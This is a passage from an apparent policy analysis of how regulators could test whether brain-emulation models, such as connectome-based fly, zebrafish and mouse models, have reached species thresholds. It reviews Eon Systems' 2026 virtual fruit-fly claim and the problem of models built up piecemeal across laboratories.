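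Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the same problem in larger networks. They used one artificial network, the "teacher", to represent a real brain, and trained a second, the "student", to reproduce the teacher's activity. The student had the same connections as the teacher but different values for the neuron and synapse properties that a connectome leaves open. They found that the connectome alone often doesn't determine the activity of a network that performs a task. However, fitting the student to recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could make it match the unrecorded neurons too. A small subset can be enough because neurons that take part in the same task tend to become more or less active together. The number of neurons that must be recorded should therefore depend more on how many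 independent patterns the activity contains than on the size of the network.

This result suggests that an examiner could check a model with a complete connectome against recordings from a modest number of well-chosen neurons. The developer would fit the model to some of the recorded neurons, and the examiner would test it on others whose recordings the developer has never seen. But the student and teacher networks differ only in their parameter values, whereas a brain also contains mechanisms that a model leaves out. The number of recordings that is enough for an artificial network is therefore probably too low for an animal.

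A model built from wiring can sometimes predict neural activity well without using any recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model from the connectome of the fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown parameters until the network could detect motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies. They report that this approach is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains. It also helped that they knew what the circuit is for, whereas nobody can name one task that would fix the parameters of a whole mouse brain. For a regulator, this means that a developer who has recorded nothing may still have a model with accurate activity.

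### Firing rates, correlations and patterns

The easiest activity tests to run compare summary statistics. Linssen and Koene propose a battery of them, because no single measure is enough to compare two systems with so many changing parts. The table lists the main measures and a fault that each could reveal.

| Measure | What the examiner compares | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Firing level | Spikes per second, by neuron or group | Near-silence, or seizure-like firing |
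| Intervals between spikes | The spread of gaps between one neuron's spikes | Firing as regular as a clock |
| Correlations | How closely pairs of neurons rise and fall together | Missing shared inputs |
| Main patterns | The few patterns that account for most of the correlated activity | One global rhythm where the animal has many |
| Repeating sequences | Orders of firing that recur | Absent sequence-generating circuits |
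| Synchrony | How many neurons fire in step | Artificial lockstep |
| Responses | Activity at rest and after a stimulus | A model that is active only when driven |

The Berkeley fly model would fail the first and last rows for a resting fly, because its neurons are silent without input.

Linssen and Koene acknowledge that no standard battery of tests exists, that nobody knows which scores are good enough, and that even a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient. The animal-to-animal baseline can provide a standard for which scores are good enough.

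Statistics can also match when the wrong neurons are active. Swapping the activity of a fly model's sugar-sensing neurons with that of an equal number of bitter-sensing ones would leave the overall distribution of firing rates unchanged. The examiner should therefore compare individual neurons wherever the species allows it. In the worm, researchers can identify the same neuron in every animal, and in the fly they can usually identify a neuron's type. Neurons in the mouse cortex have no exact counterparts in other mice, so the examiner has to compare cell types or regions, or fit a rule that translates one animal's activity into another's.

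### Predicting recordings the model has not seen

In a harder test, the examiner gives the model a stretch of recorded activity and scores its forecast of what came next. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to larval zebrafish. The team recorded 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old larva for about two hours while showing it nine kinds of visual scene, such as drifting stripes, flashes and darkness. The fish was paralysed, so the team measured its attempts to swim from the nerves in its tail.

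A forecast covers 32 time steps of 0.914 seconds each, or about 29 seconds. The model sees either the preceding four steps (under four seconds) or the preceding 256 (about four minutes). The score for predictions $h$ steps ahead is the mean absolute error,

$$\text{MAE}^{h} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\hat{A}^{t}_{h,n}-A^{t}_{h,n}\right|$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the predicted activity of neuron $n$, $A$ is the recorded activity, and $T$ is the set of starting points. Models train on 70% of the recording from eight of the scenes, use 10% for tuning and face the remaining 20% as the test. The ninth scene, in which each side of the fish's view turns light or dark, appears only in the test.

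Lueckmann and colleagues include two baselines that need no training. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other uses the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the stimulus. The trained models mostly beat both. But with only four steps of context, 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus baseline when predicting 32 steps ahead. With longer context, four kinds of model did about equally well, including one that predicts each neuron from its own past without using the other neurons.

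The most important result for an examiner is that a program that treats every neuron as if it had no connections can match the best forecasters on this benchmark. A good forecast is therefore weak evidence that a model reproduces a brain's circuits. The scene left out of training was a more revealing test, because a model that relied on information about the stimulus did poorly on a stimulus it had not been trained on. An examiner should therefore hold back some whole conditions from training, as well as the last few minutes of the others.

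The error measure can also favour a model that is always silent over one that fires realistically. Suppose a neuron is active (1) in a random 10% of time steps and silent (0) in the rest. A model that always predicts silence is wrong 10% of the time, so its error is 0.10. A second model fires as often as the real neuron but at unrelated moments. It is wrong whenever it fires and the neuron doesn't, or the reverse, so its error is $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. Yet the second model could be a good emulation, since an emulation need only do what the animal might have done. Lueckmann and colleagues accept that their measure captures little of how activity is distributed, and they suggest adding others, such as a measure of how a neuron's activity relates to its own past.

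Brains are partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would make some errors on the benchmark, and nobody knows how many. The benchmark also covers only one fish, so it provides no baseline for variation between animals. Lueckmann and colleagues expect models trained on this fish to predict other fish less well, so a regulator could not use the benchmark to tell a poor model from a good model of a different larva.

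The recording is also slow. The microscope scans the brain about once a second and detects calcium, which rises after a neuron fires. Zebrafish neurons can fire around a hundred times a second. An examiner can use such a recording to check slow changes in activity, but not the intervals between spikes or the synchrony in the table above.

### Why perturbation tests are the strongest evidence

Suppose the examiner could record every neuron perfectly. Some models would still match all the recordings and be wrong. Take a neuron Y that receives input from neurons X and Z, where X simply copies Z. A connectome shows both connections but not their strengths, $p$ and $q$. Y's activity is

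$$y = p\,x + q\,z = (p+q)\,z$$

In the animal, $p$ is 0.1 and $q$ is 0.9. In the model, the developer has set $p$ to 0.9 and $q$ to 0.1. All three neurons behave identically in the model and the animal, however long anyone records them. But if the examiner silences X in both, Y's activity falls by 10% in the animal and by 90% in the model.

Perturbation tests separate such cases because they disrupt the usual correlations between neurons, whereas passive recordings show only the combinations of activity that the brain produces on its own. Zanichelli and colleagues write that passive recordings alone are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and they call for data from targeted perturbations. Researchers can perturb neurons with optogenetics, which gives chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein so that light switches them on or off. Some have proposed doing this systematically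 across the worm's whole nervous system.

For each perturbed neuron or cell type $j$ and each recorded neuron $i$, the examiner calculates the effect

$$E_{ij} = \bar{a}_i(j\ \text{perturbed}) - \bar{a}_i(j\ \text{untouched})$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the average activity of neuron $i$ over many trials. The examiner does this for the model and for several animals, then judges the model's effects against the animal-to-animal baseline. The developer should submit the model before the experiment, so that nobody can fit it to the answers. The most useful neurons to perturb are those for which the model and a rival version of it, such as one with shuffled wiring, predict different effects.

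There is some evidence that biological detail can help a model predict responses to perturbation, which go beyond the activity it was fitted to. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues compared standard artificial networks with versions that had spiking neurons and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells. They found that some of these features improved predictions, both in simulated data and in recordings from living mice.

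Perturbing neurons with light usually affects many cells at once and can drive them harder than any natural input would. The Berkeley group activated 106 cell types, about 1% of the fly's, and scored a single movement. Recording the rest of the brain's response to each perturbation would take much more work. Perturbation tests also use living animals, which is awkward for a rule intended to protect them, so a regulator should collect the animal data once, keep it secret and reuse it for every model of that species.

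### The NeuroAI Turing Test

None of these tests says how close is close enough. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a general answer. A model passes if both its behaviour and its internal activity differ from an animal's by no more than one animal's differ from another's. The examiner chooses a measure of difference $\mathcal{M}$ and calculates two sets of distances:

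$$\Delta_{\text{animal}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

$X_i$ is the recorded activity of animal $i$, and $X_m$ is the model's activity under the same conditions. Informally, the test is $\Delta_{\text{model}} \le \Delta_{\text{animal}}$, but both sides are sets of distances, so the formal definition has two conditions. A statistical test must not find a significant difference between the distributions of the two sets, and the model's distances must not be systematically larger, as measured by a summary such as the median.

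The distances need correcting for noise, because a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from one trial to the next. Without a correction, two identical brains would look different. Feather and colleagues split each animal's trials into two halves and use the agreement between the halves as a measure of reliability. For a simple correlation between animals $A$ and $B$, the corrected value is

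$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r(A_1, B_2)}{\sqrt{r(A_1, A_2)\; r(B_1, B_2)}}$$

where the subscripts mark the halves. If the two animals correlate at 0.6, and their own halves agree at 0.8 and 0.7, the corrected value is $0.6/\sqrt{0.56}$, or about 0.80. Feather and colleagues also allow an adjustment for the fact that each half has only half the trials, which replaces each reliability $r$ in the denominator with $2r/(1+r)$. With that adjustment the answer is 0.70. The gap between 0.80 and 0.70 could easily decide a verdict, so a regulator would have to prescribe one formula. The correction also assumes fairly reliable neurons, and it can break down when the two halves barely agree.

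One objection to the test is that it is too lenient when recordings are few or noisy, because the animals then look so different from one another that a poor model fits within the spread. Feather and colleagues reply that this is a fault in the data. They recommend measuring how the agreement between animals changes as researchers add neurons, stimuli and repeats, and treating a pass on limited data as a reason to collect better data. A regulator may have to decide before better data are available. It could instead accept a dataset as a reference only if the agreement between animals has stopped rising as the dataset grows.

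The statistical condition is also lenient because it treats a failure to find a difference as a match. Three animals give three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. Even if the model's three distances are the largest, a one-sided rank test on the six distances gives a probability of exactly 1 in 20, which is not below the usual 5% level. The model therefore cannot fail this condition, and the verdict depends entirely on the choice of summary. The equivalence tests used for behaviour would avoid this.

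Feather and colleagues argue that the test is not impossibly strict, because models already come close to passing it in several areas. The best models reach or approach 90% of the agreement between animals for the first 200 milliseconds of response in a macaque's visual cortex, a mouse's visual cortex, and a part of the rodent brain involved in navigation. They fall well short in hearing, language and a region of the monkey's frontal cortex. If the test were too strict, a regulator would miss simulations that had crossed the threshold. The regulator could lower that risk by scoring regions separately, as Feather and colleagues allow, so that a poor score in one region doesn't hide a match in another.

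Feather and colleagues leave the choice of measure $\mathcal{M}$ to the user, which they regard as a protection against models optimized for a single score. In regulation, this flexibility would instead let a developer who wants its model to fail the test choose the measure on which it does worst. The examiner should fix several measures in advance, including a strict one, because a flexible rule for translating between the model's activity and the animal's can make up for faults in the model.

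### Zebrafish agents that claim to pass

Keller and colleagues mainly wanted to build a richer model than their controller, described at the start of this section. They trained artificial agents to reproduce the larva's cycle of trying and giving up. Each agent is a simulated swimmer with five motorised joints and a small camera image for sight. It is run by LSTMs, a standard type of neural network that keeps a memory of past inputs. The agent generates its own reward, which researchers call intrinsic motivation, and receives none from its surroundings.

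The agent first learned to swim freely in simulated water, where moving forward changes what it sees. The researchers froze its memory of how swimming normally affects the view. They then fixed its head in place, so that swimming changed nothing, and let it build a new memory. At each moment the mismatch between the two memories' predictions is $\epsilon_t$, and the reward is

$$r_t = \left|\hat{\epsilon}_t - \epsilon_t\right|$$

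where $\hat{\epsilon}_t$ is a running average of the mismatch. A separate penalty discourages effort. Agents trained this way settled into a stable cycle of swimming and resting. Agents with four other kinds of self-generated reward ended up either always active or always passive.

Keller and colleagues compared the agents' internal activity with recordings from living larvae around the moments when the fish gave up. They matched every recorded neuron and astrocyte to the single unit in the agent whose activity correlated with it best. The agents accounted for nearly all the variation in one fish's activity that another fish's activity could predict. They describe this result as "passing the NeuroAI Turing test on this dataset".

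The last three words limit the claim considerably. The dataset covers one behaviour, and the larvae agreed with one another almost perfectly, which suggests that much of the brain does something simple and repeatable at these moments. Such data can rule out few models. The researchers base the claim on reaching that ceiling and do not describe a comparison of the two sets of distances. They did test rivals, including the two-total controller, random activity and a brain-wide average from another fish, and all of these scored much lower on brain activity, so the result is more than chance. Still, picking the best-matching unit from a large network inflates its score. If a smoothed recording contains only about five independent values, the best of 500 random traces will typically correlate with it at about 0.98. An examiner should give every rival model as many units to choose from as the developer's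 model has.

A perturbation test would be more informative. Living larvae do not reliably give up swimming without their astrocytes. An examiner could silence the units in the agent that match astrocytes and see whether the agent keeps swimming. If it still gave up at the usual time, the match would be a coincidence of timing.

Even a complete pass would not make the agent a neuron-level emulation of a zebrafish. It contains no zebrafish wiring, its units are not models of cells, and it would fail the 2025 checklist because of how it was built. Keller and colleagues argue that its memory comparison and running average do the same jobs as particular neurons and astrocytes, so one could call it a very coarse emulation of a single function. Feather and colleagues would not object to this, since they say their field usually does not aim to copy every biological detail. A regulator with a species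 threshold would get a false alarm if it used activity alone, so it should apply the activity tests only to models that already meet its minimums for size and wiring. It should also expect more such passes. The zebrafish work has since appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) extends the approach to fruit flies.

### How much of each brain anyone can record

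All these tests need recordings from living animals, which become much scarcer as brain size increases. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best coverage at about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, about 50% of the neurons in the worm and about 1% in the mouse. Recordings from freely moving animals are scarcer still, so an examiner will often have to run the model as if the animal's head were held still.

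The 1% for the mouse corresponds to about a million cortical neurons, recorded through slow calcium signals. Electrodes can resolve single spikes but capture only several thousand neurons at once, or about 0.01% of a mouse's brain. Benchmarks for models use fewer neurons than these calcium recordings. Lueckmann and colleagues point out that the dataset for one well-known competition to predict activity in the mouse's visual cortex covers under 0.1% of the animal's neurons.

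The million recorded neurons all come from the cortex, which holds only 13 or 14% of a mouse's neurons, so even a perfect match there would provide almost no evidence about the rest of the brain. A random sample of 1% of the whole brain would be more than enough. By the arithmetic used for behaviour, 299 randomly chosen neurons that all matched would limit the share of mismatched neurons to about 1%. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result might suggest using the wiring to infer the activity of the unrecorded neurons, but an examiner can't do this for a mouse because no complete mouse connectome exists.

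| Question about a mouse model | What a board can conclude today |
|---|---|
| Does the visual cortex respond to images as a mouse's does? | Yes or no, for the images tested |
| Is slow activity across much of the cortex lifelike? | Partly, where recordings exist |
| Do individual neurons fire at the right moments? | Only for small samples |
| Do deep regions, including those that process pain, behave correctly? | Only for small samples |
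| Does activity across the whole brain match a mouse's? | It can find a mismatch but cannot confirm a match |

In the test in the last row, a single clear mismatch can show that a mouse model is inaccurate somewhere, but a match in every recorded region leaves most of the brain untested. If the developer is reluctant to have its model meet the threshold, a low score needs an independent run before the board counts it. The rule that an untested feature counts as present works when a developer withholds data. Here nobody has the data for the unrecorded regions, so applying the rule automatically would classify every large mouse model as having reached the mouse threshold.

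Larval zebrafish are much better suited to trying out activity tests. Researchers are also mapping the wiring of the ZAPBench fish, and the finished map would let an examiner check structure and activity in the same animal. The fish's electron-microscope images contain roughly 190,000 cell bodies, including glia, and a preliminary alignment matched about 45,000 of them to the activity recording.

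### Practising on brains with known answers

No real brain is fully known, so nobody can check whether a method for turning brain data into a working model gets the right answer. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* describes testing such methods on virtual brain tissue instead. The foundation's software grows tissue whose every connection and function the organisers know, then produces the data that a microscope would have collected from it. Contestants receive only the data and try to reconstruct the circuit. The organisers score the result on its structure, its activity and whether it performs the original's function. The tasks start easy and get harder, just as researchers first trained image-recognition programs on simple pictures.

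The organisers need such a test because, according to a December newsletter from Carboncopies (2025), no validated working model exists of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. The foundation wrote this before the launch. It campaigns for brain emulation, but this doesn't affect the scoring, because the true circuit is known.

The challenge tests the method and does not directly test a particular mouse model. A good score would show a regulator that the developer's method can recover a circuit from data, but a bad score would show little, because the developer may have wanted to fail.

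A regulator could also use synthetic brains to test its own examiners. Suppose it generates 100 synthetic brains and makes two copies of each, one faithful and one with the synapse strengths scrambled. If 92 of the faithful copies and 15 of the scrambled ones pass the examiner's battery of tests, the battery has a missed-crossing rate of 8% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. Tests on living animals could not measure these rates, because nobody has a model of a living animal's brain that is known to be faithful.

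The rates would hold only for brains like the synthetic ones. A virtual brain contains only the mechanisms its designers included, so a test battery could score perfectly on it and still miss what a real brain does with hormones or signalling peptides. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued at a Carboncopies workshop in 2025 that inferring function from brain data is fundamentally hard at large scale, and that solving the problem may require molecular measurements. If he is right, synthetic brains without those molecules would make both the developers' methods and the examiners' tests look better than they are.

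## Applying the checks to the fruit fly "upload" announced in March 2026

In early March 2026 Alexander Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video on X. On the left, an animated fly walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to groom itself when dust settles on it, then walks on and eats. On the right, dots in the shape of a fly's brain flicker above the caption "simultaneous brain emulation". Wissner-Gross wrote that the emulated brain's "own circuit dynamics" drove the behaviour, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. On 8 March Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, calling the result "a real uploaded animal".

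No authority had a rule that applied to the simulated fly. Suppose a review board had to decide whether the simulation had reached a fruit-fly threshold. For its structural test, the board uses the survey's five requirements for a minimal brain emulation, with the 90% line for neurons. It also considers comparisons with living flies.

### What Eon built

In a technical post two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems described the system as an integration of parts that other researchers had already published. The brain is the Berkeley group's point-neuron model, whose lead author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints, built from an X-ray scan of a real fly.

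The simulated brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. The program first turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg or the proboscis activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. The brain model then calculates its response, and the program converts the activity of a few output neurons into commands for the body. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next. Eon warns that this cycle may be too slow for some behaviours.

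Most of the outputs are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 sets forward speed, and others trigger grooming. The motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon acknowledges that they work in networks rather than individually. Its staff chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body.

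The commands contain no leg movements. NeuroMechFly's walking controllers, which learned to imitate real flies and were slightly modified by Eon, produce those movements. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord produce them, as the newsletter Preserving Hope explained in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Eon's system includes none of these neurons.

The simulation uses a separate model for vision, the model by Lappalainen and colleagues that learned to detect motion. Eon feeds this model's predictions into the matching neurons of the brain model, but describes them as "somewhat 'decorative'" because they hardly affect what the fly does. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, the visual model also supplied the flickering dots in the video. If so, the neural activity shown in the video had little to do with the behaviour shown beside it.

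### Structure: just short of the minimum

Eon reports no changes to the brain model's wiring or neurons, so the board can start from the assessment of the Berkeley model. That model meets every minimum requirement except the one on cell types.

Eon's additions don't change this. The visual model represents 64 cell types in more detail, but the brain model already contains those neurons, so an examiner should count them once. The visual model also covers only part of the visual system.

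The model includes neurotransmitters and connection strengths in a crude form, though Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that it lacked both and that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the fly's brain. Techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) reproduces the article containing the interview. The model's larger gaps are ones that Eon itself names, chiefly learning and internal states such as hunger. Without a hunger state, the simulated fly should respond to sugar in much the same way whether or not it has just eaten.

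The board's finding on structure would be that Eon has a connectome-based model that narrowly misses the minimum for an emulation.

### Notice: a good draft with important gaps

Eon had no duty to notify anyone, but its technical post covers much of what a notice would need.

| Item | What Eon disclosed | What a board would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | The wiring map, brain model, visual model and body | The version of each, and the changes to the walking controllers |
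| Values set by hand | That staff chose the links between neurons and movements | The values, and how many alternatives the staff tried |
| Omissions | A long list, including learning, internal state and most descending neurons | Little more |
| Stimuli | Tastes, dust and visual scenes | The number of runs and copies, and the total simulated time |
| Tests | "91% behavior accuracy" | What the figure measures, and any failures |
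| Public claims | "A real uploaded animal" | How this fits with the technical post |

Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, pointed out that the post never explains the 91%. The figure may come from the Berkeley group's feeding test, in which 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were confirmed in living flies, though this is only a guess. If so, it measures how well a brain model without a body predicted a single movement, and is no evidence about the fly in the video.

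The limitations that Eon lists in its post are fairly credible. Eon had no threshold to stay under, and it was trying to impress the public and investors, so admitting these limitations went against its interests.

A regulator could also have heard of the project months before the video appeared, because specialists already knew about the fly and any of them could have alerted an authority. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton, a neurobiologist at the University of Washington, says she saw Eon present a poster on its virtual fly at a 2025 conference. Eon had approached her and a colleague about working together earlier that year.

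The board would return the notice as incomplete. For a rule about suffering, the most important missing item is the total simulated time. The board should also ask Eon to register its next project now, because the company wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, according to The Verge. The reporter called that timeline ambitious, "to put it generously".

### Behaviour: the film cannot be credited to the brain model

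The video shows the fly finding food, grooming and feeding, all of which are innate behaviours. Eon has not yet given the body an escape response, and, as Bates remarked, "the fly does not fly". If an examiner had drawn three behaviours at random and the model had matched living flies on all of them, it could still fail up to 63% of the full list, at 95% confidence ($1-0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$). The video is weaker evidence than such a test because Eon picked the three behaviours itself and showed no living flies for comparison.

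The behaviour on screen may also depend little on the brain model. Preserving Hope argues that a script with a few rules would produce much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The script would need one more rule to turn the fly towards food. The newsletter also points to an earlier film from the developers of NeuroMechFly, in which their fly performs a task without a connectome and behaves much like Eon's. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that the arena may be so simple that only one action is correct at each moment. In that case, Eon's video could not show whether the brain model was selecting the fly's actions.

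One control run would settle the newsletter's claim. Eon would replace the brain model with the script and change nothing else, and the examiner would compare the two runs on the order of the behaviours, the time to reach food and the shape of the path.

Shuffling the connectome would instead test whether the fly's particular wiring matters. It probably does, since shuffling almost abolished the Berkeley model's response to sugar, and a shuffled version of Eon's fly would probably seldom eat. As with Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly, the checks would most likely show that the behavior of Eon's fly depends on its wiring, but that a few lines of code could produce the same behavior in this arena.

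Other researchers suspect that Eon's result does not depend on which brain is simulated. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton's team connected a simulated roundworm connectome to a fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train a network between the two until the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in Eon's way might produce a walking fly.

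How far this applies to Eon depends on how it joined the parts of its simulation, which is disputed. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, but Eon's own post describes links set by hand and controllers that imitate real flies. If the links were set by hand, the brain model would have to trigger grooming and feeding at the right moments, though the body would still supply a realistic walk. Checking which account is correct would require the code. In their public reviews, eLife's reviewers of *The digital sphinx* noted that Eon had made its claims without a paper, preprint or code repository.

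The reviewers also criticized the worm experiment because Brunton's team had not tried replacing the worm's brain with a random network, a shuffled worm connectome or some other simple system. One reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm circuit might have helped produce the walk. Another asked how the team could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they hadn't known it from the start. A board faces the same problem with every model it receives, and control runs are its best method for detecting a meaningless one.

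The board would record the fly's behaviour as untested rather than failed, because one would expect the same film from a good brain model or from no brain model at all.

### Activity: evidence for the parts but not for the whole

The best evidence for Eon's system comes from published tests of the Berkeley brain model and the visual model against living flies. But each model was running alone in those tests. In Eon's system, the brain model also receives input from the visual model and, through the body, from its own earlier outputs, and either input could change its activity. Eon's post contains no comparison between the combined system and recordings from flies.

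Preserving Hope and the Carboncopies Foundation both ask whether the model has a working internal compass. Flies have a physical ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the animal turns (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). An examiner could turn the virtual fly and watch whether a patch forms and follows the turn. The test is demanding because no neuron in the model fires without input. It is also fair, because Eon's hand-set links affect only the inputs and outputs, so a pass would be hard to attribute to tuning.

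Carboncopies also asks whether the simulated fly switches between internal states as a living one does, and whether it carries an individual fly's memories. Eon's list of omissions largely answers the first question. The second matters for uploading a particular fly, but not for a species threshold.

For the activity check, the board could accept the evidence for the feeding and grooming circuits and for motion vision, each of which was tested separately. It has no such evidence for the rest of the brain.

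### Whether uploading comes in levels

Andregg told The Verge that he stood by his claim and that he and his collaborators thought the fly was "conscious in a limited sense". None of the four checks can test for consciousness. After the reporter passed on the experts' criticisms, Andregg still stood by his claim but conceded that the work "isn't a perfect replica of a fly" and said Eon had never claimed it was. He did not see uploading as binary and described "different levels" of it.

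This is partly right, because fidelity comes in degrees. Eon's staff have also described the work more modestly than the headline did. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. According to the newsletter Preserving Hope, nobody in the field would have objected if Eon had announced the first closed loop between connectome-based brain models and a body model. The newsletter describes the company's reasons for the stronger claim sympathetically, since a start-up needs investors and the careful post alone would have reached perhaps a few hundred neuroscientists.

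Preserving Hope objects mainly to the word "upload". An uploaded photo is the photo itself, and nobody would call a rough sketch of it a partial upload. If Eon's fly counts as a "partial upload" because some of its parts come from a connectome, then the Berkeley model and the visual model were partial uploads before Eon used them, and so is every other neuroscience model that includes wiring data.

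Gil (2026) reported in *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* that within days of the male fly's map appearing in September, programmers had it playing video games such as *Doom*. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. A fly that played a rhythm game had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible trained program produced the behavior and the connectome was "beside the point". A duty that applied to partial uploads would cover all of these projects, which would be a practical problem for a regulator.

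Levels could still work in a rule if each one had a test, as the columns of the 2025 checklist do. Andregg gave no tests. In its post, Eon promised a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, which it expected to share and open to comment in the "medium-term future". By early October 2026 there was no public sign of that framework, of a peer-reviewed paper by Eon on the embodied fly, or of an independent test of it, though a draft or some code may have circulated less visibly. Seven months is short for peer review, so the lack of a paper isn't evidence of poor work. Code takes less time to release, and Shahab Bakhtiari, who studies neuroscience and AI at the University of Montreal, told The Verge in March that other scientists would need it to reproduce and evaluate the claims.

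### The finding a board could have signed

The board would have to choose its members carefully. Andregg's announcement thanks both Sandberg and Kording as advisers to Eon, and Shiu co-wrote the 2025 survey that supplies the structural test. None of them should sit on the case, although it would be hard for Eon to object to standards that its own advisers and staff helped to write. The board could have signed the following in March 2026, and no evidence made public since then would have changed it:

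Eon Systems has built a connectome-based model of the adult fruit fly's brain and connected it to a virtual body. The model falls short of a minimal brain emulation because its neurons lack properties specific to their cell types. Published tests support the model's feeding and grooming circuits. The video of the virtual fly is not evidence of fidelity, since a short script might produce the same behaviour with the same body. The board finds that the system has not reached the fruit-fly threshold. Eon must complete its notice and supply a working copy, including the links between brain and body, so that the system can be run independently.

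The rule that untested features count as present does not reverse this finding, because an examiner can see from the model's equations that the cell-type properties are missing. If the regulator accepted labels as cell types, however, the model would meet all five structural requirements, and its untested behaviour and activity would count as present. The board would then have to treat the model as having crossed the threshold until an independent run showed a mismatch with living flies.

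A new version of the model could also change the finding. Andregg explained that Eon could not trace the fly's motor neurons because the FlyWire project had not scanned the body. That obstacle is now smaller because the male map includes the nerve cord, and The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior new embodied connectome reveals* describes another connectome, published in Nature in June 2026, that adds the nervous system's connections with the body. If Eon used such a map and gave each cell type its own measured properties, the model would probably pass the structure check.

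The board would then need evidence from living flies. The most persuasive would be a working compass and correct predictions, made before the experiment, of how activity changes when researchers silence neurons outside the feeding circuits. The simulated fly, in a body that Eon did not build, would also have to behave within the normal range of real flies. It would have to do this on tasks that the examiner chose and that both the script and the shuffled wiring failed.

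## Models assembled gradually from partial components

Eon's fly came to the review board as a single system with a launch date, but mouse models will probably arrive in stages. An animal welfare committee can write rules about "each mouse" because a mouse is complete on the day it reaches the laboratory, whereas a simulated mouse brain may never have a day on which it is complete. Its builders might model the visual cortex this year, switch to more detailed neurons next year, and add a learning rule and a body later, perhaps in another country. Anyone writing a rule that names an animal has to specify which of these additions brings the model under the rule, and who is responsible when no single group made them all.

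### Four routes to the same model

The online proposal *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* suggests dividing a brain into modules, training a neural network to imitate each one, and replacing the networks with more realistic simulations as scans of each region become available. Because a rough version of the whole brain would exist early on, a regulator who tracked only how much of the brain was modeled would see little change while the model became steadily more faithful.

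A team can also add detail to a model without changing its size. Linssen and Koene describe how modellers simplify a neuron that has thousands of compartments. The error grows gradually as they remove compartments, and there is no established rule for how many are enough. A team that adds compartments has the same problem, because the error shrinks just as gradually.

Eon assembled its model by joining parts that other researchers had published. A developer can also deliberately split a model across separate programs or companies so that each part stays under the threshold. From outside, a split model looks the same as a set of parts that nobody has joined yet. The difference is the developer's intent, which is much harder to inspect than a model.

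### Ten laboratories, one mouse

Suppose ten laboratories each model a tenth of a mouse brain, about 7 million neurons, and agree on a common format for the signals that pass between regions. Each model has verified wiring, diverse cell types and point neurons that run at the timescale of spikes. It meets four of the survey's five requirements for a minimal brain emulation and fails only because it includes too small a share of the brain's neurons. If the law requires a licence only for models that meet all five, none of the laboratories needs one.

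Anyone who downloads nine of the parts and connects them has a model with 63 million neurons, which is 90% of the usual estimate for a mouse and enough to cross the threshold. That person may have written only one short script, while the people who spent years building the parts never came close to the threshold.

The model also need not be in one place, because the ten laboratories could run their parts at the same time and exchange spikes over the internet. A message might take a tenth of a second to cross an ocean and return, which is far too slow for a brain running at natural speed. But if all ten programs ran at a hundredth of natural speed, the delay would be one millisecond of simulated time, about as long as a signal takes between neighbouring neurons. The parts would then affect one another as they would on one machine, even though no single computer held the whole mouse brain.

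The 90% threshold may also come too late. The cortex has only about 19% of a mouse's neurons, so two of the laboratories could hold all of it between them. If they combined their parts, they would have a complete, accurately wired mouse cortex while holding at most 20% of the mouse's neurons.

A short list of conditions that each prompt a closer look would help flag a laboratory with a tenth of the brain, because that share would probably include a verified map of at least one whole region. The list would not help if the brain were divided more finely. A hundred laboratories with 700,000 neurons each could split up the regions so that no laboratory met any of the conditions.

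### Twenty-one small steps

A single laboratory can build up to a whole-brain model without joining separate models together. A model that starts at the lowest level in all seven construction columns of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues can advance 21 steps in total. The table shows one plausible order for those steps.

| Steps | What the team changes | Requirements met, of five |
|---|---|---|
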